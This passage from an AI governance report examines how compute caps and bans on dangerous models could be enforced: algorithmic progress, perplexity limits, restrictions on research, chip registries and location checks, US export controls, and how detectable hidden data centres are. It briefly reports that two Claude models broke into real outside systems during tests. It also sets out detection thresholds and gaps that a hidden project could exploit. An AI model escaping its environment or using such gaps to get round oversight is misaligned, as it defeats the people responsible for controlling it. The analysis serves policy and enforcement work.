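The plan in *A Narrow Path* is meant to last twenty years. If the computing needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year over that time, work that now needs 10^27 FLOP would need about 3 × 10^17, which a single H100 could do in five minutes. The trend would surely slow long before then, but a plan that relies on a compute cap for two decades has to either assume a dramatic slowdown or bring one about. Aguirre concedes that a computing limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved 2.5-fold a year, as image recognition once did.

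### Today's models and a limit of 10^27

The highest limits may already be too loose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people often overestimate how much computing the company's models need and that many used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

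A ban above 10^27 would therefore have allowed most of these models, which used less than a tenth of that much computing power. The disclosure doesn't name the models that fell below 10^26. A LessWrong user replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 did, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more. If that is right, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which both broke into real outside systems during tests, used less than a tenth of what *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would allow.

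Both of those plans have other rules for such models, including ControlAI's breakout condition and training licence. The cap at 10^27 is meant to prevent superintelligence and would be nearly useless as a substitute for a breakout ban. MIRI's cap at 10^24 would come much closer to replacing one, but it would also outlaw new models that are weaker than ones already in use.

backslashN drew a broader lesson. The author of the post had in mind Plan A, a proposal under which the world could safely publish algorithmic advances because governments would monitor every computer cluster big enough to exploit them. If the best models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner than the plan assumed.

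### Gains after the main training run

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, which has traditionally used most of the computing power, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The finished model also uses computing power whenever it works on a task, and it often does better when it reasons for longer.

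A rule that counts only pretraining misses gains made after pretraining, and these have grown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This timing is consistent with the new methods having caused the speedup, but doesn't prove it.

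MIRI deals with this by giving post-training its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, which also applies to existing models. Aguirre's cap covers all the computing that goes into a model's output, including both training and the work done on the task. Neither fully solves the problem. MIRI acknowledges that the effect of post-training and reasoning on performance is much less well understood than that of pretraining, so its 10^23 limit is even more of a guess than its limit for whole training runs. Scher and colleagues list much more efficient use of this later computing among the developments that could undermine their agreement. A limit on training compute alone would not have restricted the long reasoning behind the July attack.

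### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, based on how well a pretrained model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms and reverse the sign. The result is the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of eight means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

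Pachocki published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards and suggested that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Perplexity limits are attractive because they account for algorithmic progress in pretraining. If a company finds a method that predicts text equally well with a sixth of the computing power, it uses fewer FLOP, but its model's perplexity stays the same.

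Kaplan welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate, but named three drawbacks. First, loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of models' capability. Second, companies could game the measure. Third, a limit on loss alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where their progress would go undetected. The third drawback is the most serious for a breakout ban, because escaping takes practical skills, such as finding flaws in software, that reinforcement learning teaches well.

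Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work on AI forecasts, describe one way to game a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think perplexity limits would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. Pachocki had also raised difficulties, including that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

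Perplexity could be a useful extra check on companies that cooperate, but it's a poor basis for enforcement. Inspectors can measure it only if they have access to the model, and the proposal relies on voluntary commitments.

### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's main answer to algorithmic progress is to stop most of it by law. Its draft agreement would restrict research that advances general-purpose AI, and possibly the design of better AI chips. It would also restrict work that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many sites. Some of this research would continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal. Scher (2026) leaves the exact boundary to others and examines how governments could detect violations.

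Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves. They could keep selling existing models but could not try to build better ones. Many of the 28 measures Scher lists apply to declared laboratories. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. An AI system would scan the laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents and report only possible violations, so that inspectors didn't learn trade secrets. Auditors might work on site full time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Staff might have to use monitored computers or work in secure rooms without personal devices.

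Inspectors would compare the code for each training run on declared chips with a list of methods that existed before the agreement. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done illegal research. Scher considers this check especially valuable because a secret group might invent a method on a few chips and then want a large cluster to use it. The check would not catch a group that has enough hidden chips of its own.

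The automated checks aren't ready. Inspectors would need proof that a laboratory had submitted all its code, and the AI reviewer would have to resist attempts to deceive it. Asking several employees to sign statements of compliance would require few resources, but Scher expects this to fail against a competent adversary. Testing models for unexplained improvements could show only that an investigation was needed.

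Small experiments are the biggest difficulty for these limits. Scher reports an analysis by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, which found that about half the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. MIRI's monitoring would begin at twice that cluster size and ten times that much FLOP. Scher calls clusters this small effectively undetectable. Chip rules alone therefore can't prevent discoveries that make the rules less effective.

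But the other half needed more, and many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Someone with eight chips may find a promising method but be unable to test whether it works at a larger scale. Few people also have the skills to advance the field. Scher's best guess is tens of thousands worldwide.

Scher also expects criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment to drive most of these people into other work. The paper includes an informal estimate, which Scher calls speculative, that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a sixfold saving would take ten years with 10% of the effort left and a century with 1%. Over a twenty-year ban, the requirement would still fall 36-fold with 10% of the effort left, reaching the same 280 chips eighteen years later than it otherwise would. With 1% left, it would fall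 by only about 30%.

However, if nine-tenths of researchers stopped, progress might slow by less than nine-tenths, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Those who continued might also include a well-funded state team, which would probably recruit some of the best researchers. But the remaining researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. Research restrictions would very probably make a compute limit work for longer, but no one has good evidence on whether they would add three years or thirty.

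### Free inquiry and surveillance

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that limiting only chips lets AI become more capable through better methods. They add that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. American law, for instance, treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces it.

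The comparison with nuclear weapon designs is fairly weak, because few people need those designs for anything else, whereas a better AI training method might serve a medical model as well as a dangerous one. Computer scientists also do much of their work in public, through shared code, and often can't predict where it will lead. Scher and colleagues say they want a narrow restriction, with exceptions for specialised and safe uses, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. Nobody can judge how much legitimate work the restriction would stop until someone writes the list of forbidden topics.

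Limits on computing power also raise worries about surveillance. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary phones and laptops don't contain one. Aguirre argues that a computing cap would place duties on only a few large companies, and that monitoring could record how much computing they did without revealing their data or models. Aguirre admits, though, that from a national perspective the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation.

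This is a good defence of hardware rules, but it doesn't cover research rules. Scher's catalogue includes interviews with scientists, lie detectors, undercover operations and intelligence gathering on individuals. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, and Scher rates them among the most effective ways to find secret projects, so a cautious government could start with them.

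MIRI's researchers make two further arguments. The first is that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than any inspection system, since between one and ten people might control it. This will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon. The second is more widely convincing. If algorithmic progress continues, ordinary computers will eventually become powerful enough to matter, and a government that still wanted to enforce the ban would have to monitor them too. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway. On this view, monitoring tens of thousands of specialists now would remove the need to monitor everyone later, assuming the government would otherwise do that rather than let the ban lapse.

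### When AI does the research

All of these estimates are based on research done by people. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. This would make some monitoring legally easier, because reading an AI system's output raises fewer objections than reading a scientist's email. Inspectors could scan the activity of models on declared chips for forbidden experiments.

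Using AI systems as researchers would make secret research much harder to find, because they are easy to copy, don't attend conferences and can't leak the project to journalists. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so scanning computing clusters would give real assurance only if it covered nearly every relevant one.

Scher proposes preventing AI from becoming too good at research. An agreement might limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Authorities could also restrict declared chips to running approved models. The code limit would probably rule out new models for professional programming, one of AI's most valuable uses. Tests can't currently show reliably the most a model can do, for the same reasons they can't rule out an ability to escape. These measures would also have to take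 effect before capable research models spread, since hidden chips could run any copy that had already leaked.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because investigators will lose one way of finding them once AI can do the experts' work. While research still depends on people, a hidden project needs both experts and chips, and investigators can look for either. After that, the project needs only the chips and a copy of the model.

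## Can AI chips be kept out of unmonitored hands?

A limit on computing power works only if the authorities know who has the chips and what they use them for. Koopmanschap and Barten split this into three tasks: supervising known chips to prevent banned work, tracking new chips from the factory to a supervised site, and finding hidden chips. Finding hidden sites takes different methods, such as satellite images, and gets much harder as the sites get smaller. Good tracking of new chips would make the search easier, because only chips made before the agreement could still be missing.

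Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could manage supervision and tracking, in the worst case by cutting power to data centres and halting chip production. They considered only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty. They also left out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Seven of the eight proposals they compared call for on-site inspectors and seven call for a registry of chip locations, but only two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

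### From the factory to the data centre

The case for tracking depends on the early stages of production, where a handful of firms do nearly all the work.

| Stage | Who does it | What inspectors could record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML alone makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light | Every machine sold and its location |
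| Fabrication | TSMC makes almost all advanced processors | Chips produced for each customer |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory delivered to each packaging plant |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, with no rival at a similar scale | A serial number for each finished chip |
| Servers | Many assemblers and resellers | The chips in each server and its buyer |
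| Data centres | Thousands of sites | Chips installed, moved and scrapped |

Packaging is probably the best place to start a registry, since it produces a finished AI chip and happens in few plants. Inspectors there could also check a plant's declared output against the high-bandwidth memory it received, because every AI chip needs a known amount. A plant that received enough memory for a million chips and declared 900,000 would have to account for the difference. The numbers would never match exactly, because some chips fail during production, so a small theft could pass as ordinary waste.

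After packaging, the chips go to server makers, resellers and data centres in dozens of countries, and each sale makes them harder to track. Most of the trouble American officials have had with export controls involves finished servers.

US export rules already provide some supervision of chip factories. They require factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, unless its designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. A US rule issued in November leaves factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer is based, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

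Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for the best AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. If weaker chips became enough for dangerous work, a secret factory would be more feasible, though still easier to spot than the data centres it supplied. Their last resort is to halt production, which would be very expensive. TSMC also makes processors for phones and ordinary computers, so inspectors would have to stop production of AI chips without stopping everything else.

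### Knowing where each chip is

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. No international registry exists. The nearest thing is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch found the buildings for only about 15% of them.

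A registry with legal force would do better, but it would have to cover nearly every chip. If it covered 99.9% of 20.2 million chips, it would miss about 20,000. If those were as fast as H100s and gathered in one place, they could do 10^25 operations in about two weeks. Fewer chips can safely go missing when the compute threshold is lower. This is so even though, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, the tracking method doesn't break down at any particular threshold, because inspectors follow each chip individually. MIRI's limit is much lower, and 1,000 missing H100s would be enough to reach it.

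Owners can also lie to a registry, so someone has to check it. The simplest method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is for inspectors to visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start this immediately, but only in countries that let the inspectors in.

The other method is to verify the chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server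 in Singapore, and longer in practice, because signals travel more slowly through optical fibre.

A slow reply proves little, since network congestion can also cause it. The method also can't reliably place a chip on one side of a nearby border. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main security problem is that someone could extract the chip's secret key and have another device answer in its place. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

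The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

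MIRI's draft agreement would make both kinds of check easier by moving chips into declared facilities, which are data centres whose operators report to the authorities and accept monitoring. It is the only one of the eight proposals to include this step. At 100,000 chips each, about 200 facilities could house all 20.2 million. Inspectors could plausibly staff that many sites full time, and a government could shut each one down by cutting off its electricity. However, universities, hospitals and small companies would lose direct control of their hardware, and whoever ran the facilities would gain much power over everyone else's computing.

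### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is serving a chatbot or training a banned model. Operators also have good reason to hide the details, because their code and weights are very valuable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, describes six largely independent ways to check. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

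Power meters are cheap and already available, and they can expose a site falsely reported as idle, because a long training run tends to keep chips busy around the clock. They are much worse at telling one busy site from another, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify training if a government were trying to disguise it. Network taps would reveal more, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Engineers could fit some taps to existing hardware, but the strongest versions would require redesigned equipment around the chips. Baker and colleagues also list analysis of the exchanged data as an unsolved problem.

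Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. The operator would record its code and data and save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would then pick some intervals at random, rerun the calculations and compare the results with the saved copies. If 5% of the recorded intervals were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false interval about 95% of the time. Both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak the operator's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Identical calculations can give slightly different results on AI chips, so inspectors would also have to tell harmless variation from fraud.

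Inspectors can't find undeclared work by repeating the declared work. To rule it out, they would multiply the number of chips by the hours the chips were available, then subtract the chip-hours they had verified. The remainder would have to be too small for an illegal run. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to verify more than 99% of them to rule out one such run. At a limit of 10^25, they would have to verify about 92%. At 10^27, they wouldn't need to check the site's work, because it couldn't do that much computing in a year.

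Physically limiting the connections between chips would reduce the amount of checking needed. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users, but groups that train a model together normally have to share updates to all its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one update is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at a megabyte a second. Governments could impose this limit with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code.

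Such a limit would work better with the higher thresholds than with MIRI's. One group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit further. The group could also run an already-trained banned model, which matters for a breakout ban because a model escapes while it is running.

### Chips that need permission to run

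Chips could also be built to run only with a digital licence, valid for a set time or amount of computing. The authorities would renew licences for owners who passed inspection. Unlike the location checks, this would disable smuggled chips without anyone having to find them, because their licences would run out.

Nobody has introduced this as part of an AI agreement, but some of the components exist. AI chips can already check their basic software when they start up and protect data while using it. Baker and colleagues point out that a government would have to trust the chip's foreign supplier not to have built in a secret weakness, and that insecure older chips might need replacing. A more ambitious version adds a separate secure processor that monitors the AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably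 design and test one variant in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but warned that most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research.

Whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make abuse harder, but it could also let one government block action against its own violations. A country that depends on AI for its economy or armed forces might prefer to make its own chips.

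Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready and work on old hardware, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues think the technical methods can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so even if the methods worked completely, they would not cover violations of the size MIRI worries about.

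### Old chips, gaming cards and Chinese factories

Tracking new production would miss the millions of chips already in use. Epoch AI could not identify which companies own about 4.5 million of them. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China in general and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to legitimate businesses that don't publish their purchases. A government could require every owner to declare its chips when an agreement began and offer to buy old ones, but honest owners would be the most likely to respond.

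Old chips matter less over time because they break down, fall behind newer models and use more electricity for the same work. If production stayed under control for long enough, the hidden stock would shrink. But better algorithms let the remaining chips do more, and a sixfold improvement each year would easily outpace the losses.

Shops sell consumer graphics cards to gamers without registration. A top model does about a fifth as many operations a second as an H100, so around 80 of them would match the 16 H100s at which MIRI's monitoring begins. The cards have less memory and slower connections to one another, which makes them poorly suited to training large models. Most proposals don't cover them for now, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. MIRI's draft is the only one of the eight that would control exports of chips not designed for AI. Tracking every gaming card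 would mean monitoring millions of private homes, which supporters of chip rules promise to avoid.

Chinese production threatens the strategy more directly because it could end the concentration of chipmaking that makes tracking possible. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older lithography machines because export controls keep ASML's most advanced ones out of China. The factories are known, so if China joined an agreement, inspectors could count chips there as they would in Taiwan. If China stayed out, no foreign government could register the chips, and controls on machines and memory would only limit how many were made. MIRI's draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track, which assumes that someone has the power to halt it.

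### How well US export controls have worked

No government has tried to track every AI chip, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones from Chinese companies. This is the closest real test of controlling chips. In some ways it is harder than enforcing an international agreement would be, because China does not help enforce the American rules as a member state would be expected to under an agreement. It is easier in that the United States can rely on American chip designers and needs to worry about only some destinations.

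American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips. These cases show that smuggling happens, but they give only a minimum estimate of how much occurs because they leave out shipments that go undetected.

The best-known recent dispute concerns Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose Kimi K3 model nearly matched the leading American systems. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using more of them in Thailand (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He said the chips were "likely" for training but offered no public proof. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents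 show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

If the documents are genuine and each server held the usual eight chips, the deal covered 256 chips, equivalent to nearly 600 H100s. That is tiny compared with American companies' data centres, but those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks. Export controls can keep a country's industry behind and still let through far more chips than a strict ban could allow.

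Chinese companies could also use banned chips without smuggling them. They rented computing power from data centres abroad, which American law did not restrict. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described one such attempt in early November, involving specialised cloud companies in Europe. Even a perfect location check would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

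### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department closed much of this gap on 19 November. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips (called "Super Intelligence" chips, following President Trump's September order) to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters, factories and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

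The rule also requires licences for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A customer just below the threshold could still do nearly 10^25 operations in a year. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and share work, according to Morrison Foerster. Computing at unconnected sites counts separately, so the rule is weaker against training spread across many places.

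An AI agreement could copy customer checks sooner than any other part of this system, since banks already run similar checks to prevent money laundering. Customer checks for chips have similar weaknesses to those run by banks. Whether a seller needs a licence to supply a data centre depends on what it knows at the time, and a customer may conceal its owners. The rule partly deals with this by covering later changes, so a data centre that starts serving a restricted customer needs a licence even if the original sale was legal. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so the authorities will sometimes have to establish what a customer is really running, which involves the same difficulties as checking declared work.

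Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Blackwell-generation B300 chips rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October. At that price, the money would have bought about 19 million chip-hours, enough for some 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a lot of computing for one rule to prevent, provided that Moonshot doesn't find it elsewhere.

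The effect on Chinese AI will take longer to measure. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI has delayed its next flagship model, and the rule could push the release into 2027. But the delay began before the rule, partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model, which it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design.

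This evidence suggests that restricting access to chips slows a capable developer but doesn't stop it. Doubling the time between releases would be a major success for a government that wants to stay ahead. A ban on dangerous models needs to do more than delay them, because a model that arrives six months late is just as able to escape.

### Chip security in Congress

Congress may soon go further. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It says the bill includes three measures on chips and that the House could vote within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described the bill as on track to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than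 half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but the US would still allow sales of the older H200 case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so even this stricter policy would permit exports of chips that MIRI would want inspectors to monitor in any group larger than 16. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

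The Chip Security Act comes closest to a tracking system. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among location signals, inspections and other methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". Rehman argued that an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, so visits should come at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman also considered a year too long, given how fast AI is improving.

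Both criticisms are sound, though the department could choose stricter inspections and act before the deadline. A bigger limitation is that the March version applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner would not need a security mechanism, so the authorities would have to find it some other way.

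## How large could a secret AI project be without being found?

An AI project hidden from the authorities enforcing a ban still needs chips, electricity, cooling, staff and money, and all of these leave traces. Chips appear in sales records, electricity in a power company's accounts, and cooling equipment on a roof or beside a building. Staff have families and former colleagues who may notice their work, and large payments go through banks. These traces get fainter as the project gets smaller, so a ban's success depends on whether a project small enough to hide could still build a model that can escape.

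Buying the chips leaves a much bigger financial trace than running them. At about $40,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $400 million. Running them for a year takes about 88 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost under $9 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether an organisation's accounts add up and whether its declared work makes sense. For example, a large AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Data centres also contain many specialised parts besides chips, and the suppliers of those parts could help reveal undeclared data centres. Baker's group treats all these checks as supplements to stronger methods, because each is either incomplete or too easy to evade.

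Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how visible sites of different sizes would be. The table uses their figure of about a kilowatt per chip, although Scher and Thiergart give a slightly higher one of 1.3 kW (130 MW for 100,000 H100s). The training times assume the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. MIRI would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

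| H100-equivalents | Cost of chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 million | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | $40 million | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $400 million | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 100 MW | The same on a larger scale | 7 hours | 29 days |

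A site with 100 chips could therefore exceed MIRI's limit within a year. A site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed the cap of 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*. Inspectors have to find much smaller sites to enforce a strict cap than to enforce a loose one.

### Satellites and power records

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 MW of heat. Operators usually do this with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out in a satellite image.

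Air-cooled chillers can cool a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. These are long boxes on the roof or the ground, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like the ones on millions of shops and offices.

The main evidence that satellites can find large sites comes from software that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

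Four sites are too few to show much, since software that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere from about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

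The software also has to avoid flagging too many buildings by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a country with five million commercial buildings would have 5,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other methods.

Power companies' records could provide some of that confirmation. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many, but they would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals, which also draw power steadily. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity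 of 75 MW, enough to power 75,000 H100s. A hidden site drawing only 0.1 MW would be lost among millions of ordinary businesses.

Satellites can photograph a country without its government's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a government with a covert project could deny them access to its airspace. It could also stop the power company from sharing its records. Instruments that detect vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

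All these results are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone did try to hide a site, nobody could rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they call this range very uncertain and think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Satellite searches would probably work best on owners who had simply failed to register, and worst on a state with a good security service, which could also afford the largest project.

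### Counting the missing chips

Investigators can also estimate the largest possible hidden project by counting chips with no known owner instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in that category. A hidden project that used only those chips could therefore have at most about a million.

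This limit is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s could exceed even the loosest proposed cap in about a month. A single site of that size would draw about 1,000 MW, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and would be very hard to hide. But a covert project could exceed the limit, which assumes that chips with a known owner are where they should be. Epoch AI has not located about 17 million chips, largely because it looked only for big sites that it could confirm from public sources. Some of those chips could be in a covert project even though their owner is known.

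Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite government efforts to stop them. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

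Chips smuggled into China may still be visible to the Chinese authorities. Many probably run in ordinary commercial data centres, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. But foreign inspectors would struggle to check that declaration, because the manufacturer's records would often list a buyer who no longer has the chips.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People involved in a secret project can reveal it even if it is too small for satellites to detect. Large AI models have needed big teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 people had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95%. With 30 people,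 it would be 26%.

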